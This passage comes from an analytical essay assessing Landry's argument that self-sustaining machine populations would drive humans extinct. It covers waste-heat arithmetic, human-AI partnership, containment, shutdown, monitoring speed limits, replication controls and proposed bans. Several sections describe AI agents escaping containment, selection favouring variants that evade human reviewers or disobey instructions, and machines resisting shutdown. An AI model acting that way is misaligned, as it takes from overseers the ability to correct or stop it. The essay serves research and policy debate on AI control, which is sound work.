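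## Whether machines' physical needs would make the Earth unliveable for humans

If selection eroded the original goals of a machine population, people might still live among the machines, as foxes live in cities. Landry rules this out in the last three steps of the argument, which claim that machines and living things have incompatible physical needs (step 7), that machines compete better (step 8), and that their expansion therefore eventually destroys all biological life (step 9). In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo supports step 7 by pointing out that chip factories use deadly temperatures and chemicals, and that industry already damages the environment. Both observations are true, but step 7 needs much more support.

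### Growth without a plan

Instrumental convergence leads to a similar result through planning. An AI with the goal of proving theorems might work out that more computers would help, and plan to build them. Substrate-needs convergence requires no such plan. If chip factories that drain nearby wetlands grow faster than those that don't, draining wetlands becomes more common, whatever goals the control programs have. Ellen compares this to the evolution of feathers. The filaments on small dinosaurs' front legs turned into something that could glide, though the dinosaurs had no motive for changing them.

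Whether growth comes from planning or from selection affects what could stop it. A planner may stop when it has enough for its goal, and it can foresee that overheating the planet would damage its own chips. Selection has no foresight, so it would favour factories that heat the planet until the heat slowed those factories down. But a planner could clear a continent of people within a few years if its goal required that, whereas selection takes many generations of machines. Researchers might also find a plan for expansion by inspecting an AI's internal computations, but there would be no plan to find if nothing in the system represents growth as a goal.

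### What chips need and what people can stand

Yen's summary, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, bases the incompatibility on chemistry. It puts most reactions of carbon compounds at −100 to 500 °C and those of silica at 500 to 3,000 °C. Much of the chip industry currently works in the higher range. Furnaces turn quartz into silicon at nearly 2,000 °C, and the silicon must then melt, at 1,414 °C, before it can form a single crystal. But the chemistry does not always require great heat. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves silica at room temperature, and diatoms, which are single-celled algae, build glass shells in cold seawater.

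| | What chip-making needs inside its equipment | What working chips tolerate | What people tolerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | Often 800 to 1,200 °C for wafers | Usually 0 to 70 °C, or −40 to 125 °C for chips in cars | A wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for a few hours at most |
| Toxic gas | Arsine and phosphine, among others | Far more than people, unless the gas is corrosive | Arsine is immediately dangerous at 3 parts per million |
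| Water | Tens of millions of litres a day in a large factory, extremely pure | Completely dry air | A few litres a day to drink, and far more for crops |
| Oxygen | Some steps use it and others exclude it | Air with no oxygen | Unconsciousness below about 10 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in normal air |

The wet-bulb temperature is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. When it reaches 35 °C, sweat can no longer cool the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would probably die within hours.

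Hardware tolerates many conditions that kill people, but that alone is no threat, because tolerating a condition doesn't create it. Chip-making also needs some deadly conditions, but only inside furnaces and sealed pipes. The surrounding rooms are kept at about 21 °C, with air far cleaner than a hospital's, because stray heat, dust and gas ruin wafers. Heat that leaks from a furnace also wastes energy, so selection among factories should favour better insulation. According to Yen's summary, hardware works best in the cold once it is running, so machines of this kind would do best on a cool planet, with the extreme heat kept inside furnaces.

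The argument requires the stronger claim that lethal conditions would spread over the whole planet. Machines' by-products are a more likely cause of this than their needs. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes called cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, a waste product of their photosynthesis that was poisonous to much of the life around them. The cyanobacteria did not need an oxygen-rich atmosphere, but they tolerated it, and nothing stopped them from producing more oxygen. This is a good precedent for a planet-wide change through selection, although it took many millions of years, and microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts.

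It is unclear which by-product would do the same to humans. Ellen considers temperature and pressure misleading examples, because a system could measure and control them, and expects the danger to come from innumerable subtler conditions. That may be right, but a claim about unnamed conditions is hard to check. Yen's summary names two dangers, that machines might reduce the planet's oxygen and water to protect their parts from corrosion. To bring oxygen down from 21 to 10 per cent within 500 years, they would have to lock away about 1.4 trillion tonnes a year, well over thirty times as much as all fossil-fuel burning uses now. It would be far easier for them to seal the parts, as phone makers do.

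Someone might also build the machines from carbon. Yen's summary accepts that carbon nanotube chips would reduce the risk from toxic materials, but replies that the machines would still compete with people for resources, just as humans outcompeted chimpanzees, whose bodies are very similar to ours. This is a good reply, but it makes step 7 largely unnecessary. Humans outcompeted chimpanzees partly because the two species could use the same land. If competition is enough to displace a species with nearly identical needs, incompatible chemistry is not essential to the argument, which then depends mostly on step 8.

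It is also hard to reconcile with Ellen's answer when Petillo asked whether the theory would apply to bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI. Ellen said it would not, or only to a limited extent. Such creatures might not poison the planet, but they could still take it over.

### Running out of land before running out of cold

Machines and people both use land and sunlight, but machines use sunlight much more efficiently. Crops typically store 1 per cent or less of the sunlight that reaches them, while a good solar panel converts over 20 per cent into electricity. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would produce about 80 kilowatts on average, while a person doing manual labour all day produces less than 0.1 kilowatts of useful power. Machines whose only goal was output would have little reason to leave land for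 farming.

Energy use has plenty of room to grow at first. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* points out that much sunlight only heats the ground or bounces back into space, and argues that a shortage of sunlight will never force people to choose between wild plants and food. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. Solar panels covering an area the size of Spain could supply that much, and panels covering the Sahara could supply about 18 times as much. But if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would increase 18-fold in only about 130 years.

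Supporters of Landry's argument also point to waste heat, since almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The calculation is simple. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, and the Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 K. To keep the surface at temperature *T*, machines would have to release

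120,000 TW × [(*T*/288)⁴ − 1].

Heating the Earth's surface to the melting point of lead, about 601 K, would require about 2.1 million TW, or some 107,000 times the present energy use of 20 TW. At an annual growth rate *g*, energy use would reach that level in ln(107,000)/ln(1 + *g*) years. The table applies the same method to lower temperatures and to land.

| Point reached | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 3% growth |
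| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels over an area equal to all cropland | 32 times | 150 | 120 |
| Solar panels over an area equal to all land | 300 times | 250 | 190 |
| Waste heat warms the surface by 6 °C | 520 times | 275 | 210 |
| Waste heat warms it by 12 °C | 1,060 times | 305 | 235 |
| Waste heat warms it by 42 °C | 4,300 times | 370 | 285 |
| The surface is hot enough to melt lead | 107,000 times | 510 | 390 |

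The three smaller amounts of warming are thresholds from *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), an astrophysics paper on how long planets with growing technological civilisations stay habitable. The paper concludes that energy growth of about 1 per cent a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. The simple formula gives a similar result, 42 degrees of warming after about 840 years at that rate. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, but because growth is exponential, even doubling the early warming would bring the dates forward by only about 30 years at 2.3 per cent growth.

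Landry's estimate of under 500 years is therefore arithmetically possible. Melting lead is a more extreme test than necessary, because 12 degrees of average warming would already bring lethal heat to large parts of the world. But the dates in the table depend on an assumed growth rate, and the table gives no reason to expect that rate to last. The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation, which reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, to show that such growth cannot continue indefinitely. UC San Diego reports that he regards it as neither realistic nor a prediction.

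The heat figures also apply only if the energy comes from a source other than sunlight, such as nuclear fusion. Solar panels add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture anyway. Even if machines absorbed all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including what it now reflects, the same formula gives about 27 degrees of warming. That would be disastrous for people but far too little to melt lead. Solar-powered machines would displace farms and forests long before they overheated the planet.

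Heat could also stop growth early. Chamayou (2026) argues, using cases from old mines to today's data centres, that the drive to expand technical capacity repeatedly creates the heat that halts it. Ordinary chips would fail before they made the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead, although other hardware might not, since experimental silicon carbide circuits have worked at 500 °C. This limit protects people much less, because many industrial chips would still work if the average surface temperature rose by 42 degrees, to 57 °C.

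Selection would also do little to slow growth before that point. If one of a thousand equal factories adds a furnace, it gets all the extra output but only a thousandth of the harm from the extra warming. Factories that limited their growth to protect the climate would be outgrown by those that didn't. Growth could still level off for other reasons, such as a shortage of some metal or a lack of energy sources beyond sunlight. Energy use would have to grow about a thousandfold for waste heat alone to cause 12 degrees of warming, and the theory of selection doesn't show that it would grow that much.

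### Other planets and sacred cows

Machines need not stay on Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Palladium's *The Moon Should Be a Computer* proposes computing on the Moon, which has no farms or forests to displace. When a reader of the 2023 essay pointed to the rest of the solar system, Ellen replied that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to leave for another island. Some machines might go, but those that stayed would continue to multiply on Earth.

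Ellen's reply is convincing, though limited. When rats reached new continents on ships, the rats that stayed behind kept eating grain. Likewise, the abundance of space would protect people only if something also kept the remaining machines from spreading across the Earth.

The same reader suggested that machines could have a lasting rule against doing so, citing cows in India. The Hindu majority could eat them but has long regarded them as sacred, so an intelligent species can collectively leave a resource alone for a very long time. The reader also compared a machine's aversion to pollution with a child's toilet training. Ellen answered that children depend on the adults who teach them, and that an untrained child doesn't endanger civilisation.

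Ellen replied to the point about cows that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms. Generations matter more than years here, so her objection can be consistent with her expectation that AI will cause extinction within 500 years. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations. In 500 years, machines that reproduced every three weeks would go through about 8,700 generations, although machines that lasted five years would go through only 100.

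Ellen's other replies are stronger. People benefit from living cows, which provide milk, and another reader pointed out that a family with too little grazing land can let its cow wander and feed elsewhere. Cows and humans also need similar surroundings. Above all, someone who breaks the rule and eats beef doesn't keep growing, whereas machines that broke a rule against using farmland could use what they gained to build more machines like themselves. Ellen concludes that virtually every machine would have to obey for the rule to work.

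That conclusion is too strong. Some people in India do slaughter cows, and the cows have not disappeared, partly because those who slaughter them don't multiply and replace everyone else. Machines could occasionally break the rule without disaster if others removed the violators faster than they spread. It also matters how much machines lose by obeying. For machines spread throughout the solar system, the average loss from leaving the Earth alone would be negligible, but selection acts on the machines that could use the land. A factory beside an empty wheat field could gain a great deal by expanding into it, however much sunlight other machines had near Mercury.

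In a summary, Yen describes the rule as a physical barrier between a zone for machines and a zone for living things. Only machines could maintain the barrier, because people would be too weak to repair it if the machines objected. It would have to be perfect forever, since a single pinhole could let in machines that multiply until all organic life is gone. Yen adds that people would have nothing to offer in return, because machines would do better physical and intellectual work and would have no use for human reproduction. One reader objected that this restates the familiar alignment problem, that an AI has no reason to care about people unless someone builds it to care. A pinhole also would not be enough by itself, because machines that came through would have to establish themselves and outgrow whatever the maintainers sent to remove them.

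### Whether anything would be left over

Even without a rule requiring it, machines might stop before they reached the last living things. Petillo considers the objection that consuming the final pockets of life would bring less and less benefit. Petillo replies that the sceptic has to explain why part of the biosphere would stay off limits forever when selection acts on every part of the system all the time. But selection doesn't favour expansion that uses more resources than it yields. A solar panel on a shaded cliff might never generate as much energy as it took to make, so the moss there could survive without any machine protecting the cliff.

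This offers little protection to people, who need farmland, clean water and a large enough population. The passenger pigeon shows that a species can die out even if nobody wants its last members. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. By the 1890s hunters had killed so many that commercial hunting was no longer profitable, but the remaining flocks were probably too small to breed successfully, and the last known bird died in 1914. Diminishing returns also give no protection from heat or polluted air, which would reach every place where life remained, whether or not machines used the land there.

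Step 9 goes further and predicts the end of all biological life. Some microbes live kilometres underground, and at least one can grow at 122 °C, close to the upper limit for chips in cars. An environment hot enough to kill the hardiest life would therefore destroy most current hardware too. Humans would die out under much less extreme conditions, so the step would be easier to defend if it predicted only human extinction.

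### Partnership with machines

Competitors have also merged in the past. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes, one of which became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that humans and AI could combine similarly. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes the result as a single individual that selection acts on as a whole. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the outcome depends on whether societies guide the process towards cooperation.

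Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* how such a merger could begin. Suppose the law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. Children would then inherit a combination of genes and software. If some combinations led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the human and AI together, and each might come to depend on the other. At first only the AI would be dependent, because people can live without the device.

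Rainey reports an experiment that shows why the rule matters. Researchers grew red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells, where the green ones multiplied faster. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they kept the communities with the most even mix of colours, both types were still present after 35 rounds, but when they chose communities at random, the green bacteria took over every time. Both types survived in the first case because the researchers, acting from outside the communities, selected for a result that required both.

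Rainey expects some partnerships to outgrow this need for outside support. In theoretical models, partners evolve interactions that keep their numbers in balance even after outside selection stops. Rainey (2026) suggests in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that businesses might provide another starting point. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, the system could be copied to start similar companies, which would recruit new people. Market competition would then favour the most successful combinations of people and AI, and probably the employees who were best at following the AI's decisions.

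Even a successful merger might leave people in a poor position. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and cannot live alone, while the nucleus, which descends from the other partner, controls the cell. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become essential but subordinate, since selection would act on the combination regardless of which partner had created the other. This outcome would still meet the low standard of safety in Landry's argument as long as people survived.

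Humans would survive in this role only while machines needed them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has no mitochondria left. It apparently lost them after its ancestors acquired bacterial genes that could do the one job they still needed mitochondria for. Machines could drop humans in the same way if they learned to do the last essential human job. A fully autonomous AI by definition no longer needs humans, so a partnership based on mutual need could protect people only by preventing machines from becoming fully autonomous.

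## Containment, shutdown, monitoring and limits on replication

People could try to control an AI system from outside, whatever its goals, by restricting its access to the world, keeping the means to switch it off, monitoring what it does, or stopping it from reproducing without them. On Landry's argument, all of these measures would fail against a fully autonomous AI. They are much more likely to work on a system that still needs people, although some have already run into problems unrelated to evolution.

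### Containing a system that has to be useful

Containment could completely protect a system from selection only if the system's effects on the outside world had no influence on which of its variants persist. A system would need to have no outputs to meet that condition, which would make it useless. Suppose engineers seal an AI in a building with no network connection and have it only design pumps. Manufacturers build the pumps, some sell better than others, and the developers keep the version of the AI that designed the best sellers. Selection still acts on the AI through the choices of customers and developers.

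This is a sound objection to perfect containment, but people still decide which versions of the pump designer to keep, as in the breeder scenario. Its developers can discard a version whose pumps leak. Selection would favour versions whose pumps look good to buyers, including some pumps with faults that buyers don't notice. Many products have this problem, and it is much less serious than a system that multiplies against its owners' wishes.

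Defenders of containment would limit an AI's outputs to what people can check. *Keep The Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, recommends "oracles" that only answer questions and systems built for one narrow task. Such tight limits make a system less useful. An oracle that answers 20 yes-or-no questions a day releases 20 bits of information, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. People could think hard about every answer, but they would find an agent with a browser and a bank account far more useful. Müller and colleagues argue that a trade-off between utility and controllability makes even careful breeding of AI more dangerous.

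Containment has already failed with present systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. The account gives no sign that selection among variants caused the escapes, so they are evidence of poor security more than of evolution. But self-copying software that stayed loose for weeks could go through a great many generations.

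Nobody could contain a fully autonomous AI in this way, because it would already be running the mines, factories and power stations it needs. Containment might, however, prevent a system from reaching that point.

### Shutdown and dependence

For a shutdown to work, someone has to notice the danger before the damage is irreversible, and be able and willing to act. People can stop a program in seconds and cut its electricity in minutes. Withholding spare parts takes much longer to work, since a chip may last for years. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes interruptibility a separate principle from human oversight.

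*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work for agents that operate in novel situations or take irreversible actions. For example, an operator can restore a deleted database from a backup but can't undo a chemical spill.

People's willingness to shut down an AI may be a bigger problem than their ability to do it. Hendrycks expects the savviest agents to work their way into power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives, which would make them harder to deactivate. Suppose engineers suspect that the AI running a power grid is about to cause $100 billion of damage. If staff can run the grid by hand, a shutdown might cost $5 billion, so it is worth doing if the engineers are more than 5 per cent sure. If nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand ten years later, a shutdown would cost $60 billion, and the engineers would need to be more than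 60 per cent sure to justify it, even though the off switch still works.

Operators could keep that cost down with manual controls, trained staff and regular practice shutdowns. These precautions cost money every year, so a competitor that skips them spends less.

People could stop a system only by force once it no longer needed them for power or parts. In the comments on *The Control Problem*, Ellen argues that even carpet-bombing the planet would harm humans' chances of survival more than the machines', provided the machines had enough spare production capacity. That seems right for a mature system with factories on every continent, but it is less convincing for a young one that could only just maintain itself, because it might have a single factory for some essential part. The chance to shut the system down would probably disappear over years of expansion after it became self-sufficient.

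### Supervising a company that runs fifty times faster

Human monitors need to see what a system is doing, understand it and step in in time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which changes what a system does while it operates, from review of its past actions. An auditor who reads last month's records may improve future decisions but can't change those already made.

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. It defines such control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The report's main analogy is a human CEO who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. As Clark (2025) explains in the newsletter *Import AI 435*, weeks of work pass while the CEO sleeps, and well-meaning staff develop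 procedures to bypass a CEO who is so rarely available.

If the company runs 50 times as fast as its CEO, 400 hours pass for the company while the CEO sleeps for eight, the equivalent of ten 40-hour weeks. If the CEO takes six minutes to answer a question, the employee who asked it waits five hours. If 1,000 employees each write a 500-word report for every eight hours they work, they produce 50,000 reports, or 25 million words, during the CEO's eight-hour day. At 250 words a minute, the CEO can read 120,000 of those words, or about 0.5 per cent. A CEO who ran at the same speed as the company could read 24 per cent of what the employees wrote.

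In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one*, Aguirre adds that 50 such systems could run in parallel, so each hour of a supervisor's time would correspond to 2,500 hours of machine work. Aguirre compares human control of a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors".

These problems don't depend on selection, but selection would make them worse. Suppose human reviewers remove 10 per cent of the unwanted variants in a system each day. If the system goes through one copying cycle a day, that is more than enough to stop a variant that gains 3 per cent per cycle from spreading. At 50 cycles a day, the reviewers remove only about 0.2 per cent per cycle, and the variant spreads almost as fast as it would without them. Ways of avoiding the reviewers could spread too, because teams that didn't wait for approval would get more done,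 and others would copy them.

One reply is that supervisors don't need to read everything. Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of a system's actions. A random sample of about 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty action, whether the system took 100,000 actions or 100 million. Sampling therefore works well for fast systems but not for rare disasters, because catching a fault that affects one action in a million with the same probability would require a sample of about three million.

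Automated checks can reduce the load further. If software cleared 99.8 per cent of the company's 50,000 reports, the CEO would have 100 left, just over three hours' reading. The CEO would depend on the software for all the others, and anything it wasn't designed to detect would get through. A checker that could detect more would probably be an AI system too, and someone would have to establish that it was trustworthy.

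People can also make the system wait for approval. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that compulsory authorisation delays constrain the fastest systems most. If a project requires 300 days of thinking and ten successive approvals of three days each, a human team finishes in 330 days. An AI that thinks 50 times faster needs only six days of thinking but still waits 30 days for the approvals, so it finishes only about nine times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would need 30 days. An AI that persuaded one official to give it more power would still face the other institutional and technical checks.

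This is a good answer to the slow-CEO analogy, as long as people control something the system needs, such as money or access to machinery. The paper acknowledges that its measures can't stop an agent that bypasses the checks and acts before anyone responds. Customers may also object to the waiting. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that oversight is costly and undermines the main attraction of agents, that they work on their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems, like lawyers, ask for informed consent only for important decisions. That reduces the interruptions, but the CEO is not much better off if the system decides which decisions are important.

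The speed argument is also much stronger for software than for hardware. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait months or years for the experiments behind major technological breakthroughs. This limit applies to factories but mostly not to mathematics and programming. If factories need three weeks to produce a new generation of machines, inspectors have three weeks to examine it, however fast the control programs run.

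Unlike most of Landry's argument, the speed argument already matters for systems that are far from self-sufficient. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. But *Control Inversion* allows that a technical path to controlled superintelligence might exist, through formally verified systems and a very gradual expansion of their abilities. Its conclusion is about how companies develop AI now, whereas Landry's covers every possible design.

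### Restricting replication and keeping AI dependent

The proposals so far try to catch bad results, whereas a limit on replication would remove one of the conditions for evolution. If no AI system could copy itself or build its own hardware without human approval, a variant that people rejected could not spread, even if it would have done well without the limit. Keeping people essential to some stage of production, such as making chips, would limit the replication of hardware in the same way.

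Farming has examples of both success and failure in keeping organisms dependent on people to reproduce. The bananas in most supermarkets are sterile and multiply only when people plant their offshoots, so they have never become a weed. Early farmers bred rice plants that hold on to their seeds until the harvest, which made the crop dependent on people for sowing. But some descendants of cultivated rice have regained the ability to scatter their seeds, and now infest rice fields around the world. Dependence on people is a safer limit on replication when a variant would need many changes to reproduce without them.

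A similar disagreement came up in the comments on *The Control Problem*. One reader suggested that AI faces something like natural selection for good behaviour, because it is developing while it depends on people and they constrain it. Ellen expects selection to turn strongly against following human instructions in the run-up to self-sufficiency, because obedience limits how a system can survive and spread. The reader seems to be right while people control an AI's supplies, since they can refuse to copy a disobedient variant. But Ellen is right that this protection ends when the system can supply itself.

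The dependence also has to take effect quickly enough to be useful in an emergency. If chips last five years and machines would need three years to learn to make them, the machines could replace their chips after humans cut off the supply. The people who keep the system dependent also have to avoid automating the last human job, even though doing so may look like an easy saving to the firm that pays for it.

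Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that nobody should release self-replicating agents. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, goes further in its announcement of the original paper, calling for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Müller and colleagues draw a comparison with COVID-19, arguing that the possible routes to new animal-borne diseases were known before the pandemic and that stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble. If so, regulators should limit unauthorised replication in general rather than rely on a list of forbidden routes.

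Rana and Singh point out that current rules focus on matters such as a system's intended use, abilities and cybersecurity. Those rules could miss the change from a product with occasional updates to a population of agents that change and persist. A regulator can look for the five properties Rana and Singh describe, but they give no numerical threshold for intervening.

One possible measure of containment is the reproduction number from epidemiology, *R*, which here is the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If *R* is below 1, an escape dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) copies, including the first. Copying can also introduce changes, so suppose that one in 1,000 new copies is a variant that spreads faster than people can remove it.

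| *R* | Average copies per escape | Fast-spreading variants per 1,000 escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that control need not be absolute, because escapes die out on their own whenever *R* is below 1. They also suggest that a legal limit should be well below 1, because an agent at 0.99 has about a hundred times as many opportunities to evolve as one at 0.5. Regulators could estimate *R* from trials on closed networks and from records of real escapes. The estimates would go out of date quickly, because a more capable model or a weaker defence would raise *R* even if the rules stayed the same.

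Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, make such limits harder to enforce. A developer can't revoke a variant, as Rana and Singh would require, once thousands of strangers have saved the file. These models have also improved quickly. Clark reports a study by Stanford University and the company Together AI in which models running on local computers accurately answered 88.7 per cent of single-turn chat and reasoning questions in 2025, up from about 23 per cent in 2023 and 48.7 per cent in 2024. That much ability is already beyond any central control, though answering one question is far easier than running a chip factory. Clark likens the big companies' models to elephants and whales, which are few and easy to track, and open-weight models to rats, ants and cockroaches.

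Governments could still control the chips, which only a few companies can make, but this would become less effective as smaller models became more capable. Competition between countries also makes replication harder to limit, because a country that restricts it puts itself at a disadvantage, while its protection depends on what other countries do.

### The case for not building it

Landry and Ellen conclude that people should not build fully autonomous AI. *Substrate Needs Convergence* derives this from the claim that no such system could be compatible with biological life. If that claim is true, the conclusion follows for anyone who wants life on Earth to continue. But the policy doesn't need such a strong premise. The reader who debated Ellen about dependence thought the arguments showed at most that safety is unachievable in practice, not that it is logically impossible, and that building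 AI would therefore be unwise and hubristic. Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI companies. That is reasonable, but it requires weighing the risk against what people would give up.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If that included medicine, a long delay in building such AI would mean that many people would die who could have been saved. But an AI system can do research without mining its own ore or building its own chips, so a ban on fully autonomous AI need not rule out these benefits. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre similarly wants to prohibit only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which can do plenty of harm but is not inherently unsafe the way a pet tiger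 is.

How much risk is worth taking depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose, using invented values, that a future without advanced AI is worth 1, a future with AI tools is worth 5, a future with fully autonomous AI is worth 6 if people survive it, and extinction is worth nothing. Building the autonomous system is then worthwhile at any risk of extinction below 83 per cent if the alternative is no advanced AI, but only below 17 per cent if the alternative is AI tools. Someone who expected far more from full autonomy would accept a higher risk. But an advocate of building it has to show what it offers beyond the tools, and most accounts of the benefits of AI don't separate the two.

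Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, whose wording is fairly modest because it covers only "cost-effective measures". But they argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry's objection that the principle ignores lost benefits extends beyond vaccines. He blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented, and for blindness that Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, could have prevented. A rule based on the worst case can also contradict itself. If some experts feared that AI would end civilisation, and others feared a pandemic that only AI could stop, the rule would forbid both building AI and not building it.

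Boudry's exception for catastrophic risks follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the precautionary principle who accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle". Boudry agrees that if the most worried experts are right, even immortality would not be worth the gamble, but he doubts that they are. He wants to hear more from biologists and psychologists, although two of the three people he was answering are biologists.

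Other writers reach a similar policy without Landry's argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers plans for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent AI and finds them all either unstable or worse than letting AI take over, except for not building it. The AI Futures Project, a research group, instead thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

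A ban on superintelligence has plenty of public support but little legal force. The Superintelligence Statement calls for prohibiting development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. The Future of Life Institute had counted more than 120,000 signatures by late 2025. According to the MIRI memo, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voiced support for a coordinated halt. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) explains that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed the bill or any of the three milder proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*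 (December 2026), that would let the government block dangerous models.

Most of these proposals also concern superintelligence, which differs somewhat from what Landry wants to prohibit. A ban on superintelligence would cover a superintelligent system that only answers questions and has no factories, even though it could not maintain itself. But the ban might allow an automated economy run by many programs of modest ability, even if that economy met Ellen's definition of a fully autonomous AI. To prevent such an economy, a law would have to specify which stages of mining, manufacturing and repair must continue to depend on people.

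## Alignment and AI systems that control themselves

People who doubt that humans could supervise a fully autonomous AI often want the AI itself to guard against harm. An aligned AI would work at machine speed to keep people alive. This is a serious challenge to Landry's argument because its proponents accept that selection produces harmful variants and propose a capable AI to counter them.

### An AI that foresees the drift

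One reader of *The Control Problem* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, based the challenge on three premises:

1. An AI can be aligned enough, and intelligent enough, to recognise that the harm Landry predicts is bad and do its best to prevent it, if necessary by shutting down itself and every other AI.
2. An AI like this can be capable enough to succeed.
3. People can build one that meets both conditions before it causes irreversible damage on a large scale.

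Readers may expect this AI to be a singleton. It would notice that growth was pushing the planet towards lethal conditions and would choose a different policy. The Earth's state would then depend on the AI's decisions instead of on selection.

Ellen replies that alignment itself needs a working control loop, because an AI that wants people to live still has to track what its mines and factories do, and good intentions don't improve its sensors.

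Ellen is right that any lasting guardian needs a control loop. The reader objected that an AI could do without one by designing a successor with near-perfect error correction in a single action, before having any contact with the world. But the successor would have to run factories for centuries, and it couldn't do that without checking what they did. Power grids also need control loops and mostly work, so the need for a loop doesn't show that the guardian's would fail.

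Both sides here assume what they have to prove. The second premise, that some AI could prevent the harm, contradicts step 5, the claim that no system can have enough control. Ellen's answer that no AI could do this repeats step 5. Ellen also put the burden of proof on the reader, which is fair to anyone who proposes to build such a machine. But Landry's claim covers every possible design, so it needs a proof too.

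Foresight can also help against variants that nobody has identified. Cooks don't know which bacteria are on a chicken, but a refrigerator slows nearly all of them. An AI that expected drift in general could keep its population small, rebuild its machines from master files and leave most of the planet alone. These precautions would reduce both the supply of new variants and the advantage they gain from growth, but they would also slow the AI's own growth. A singleton could tolerate slower growth, but an AI with rivals might not be able to, because less careful rivals would outgrow it. The guardian objection is therefore much weaker if several AIs compete.

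A reader of *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* expected superintelligent AIs to keep errors so rare that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun explodes. The reader also thought that if human technology stopped advancing, most cultures would put reproduction above everything else within a few thousand generations. On this view, humans face the same drift, and AI would escape it only by being far better at modelling outcomes. Ellen repeated that a more capable AI would also cause more effects for it to model. Nobody has measured whether an AI's modelling ability would grow faster than the effects it has to model as it became more capable.

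The third premise is about timing. Developers will build a series of systems before one meets both conditions, and an earlier system might be able to maintain itself without yet being a reliable guardian. The premise is plausible if people keep all the earlier systems dependent on them, and doubtful if competition discourages them from doing so.

### Whether it would shut itself down

If Landry is right that no guardian could hold out forever, an aligned AI might work this out and switch itself off. A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argued for this with a story. A werewolf bites a villager who has long protected his neighbours. The villager learns that at the next full moon he will become a monster and kill everyone in the village, and that no cure exists and no cage can hold him. The reader expected him to kill himself before then. In a more ambitious version, he also makes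 sure that no werewolf can ever bite a villager again.

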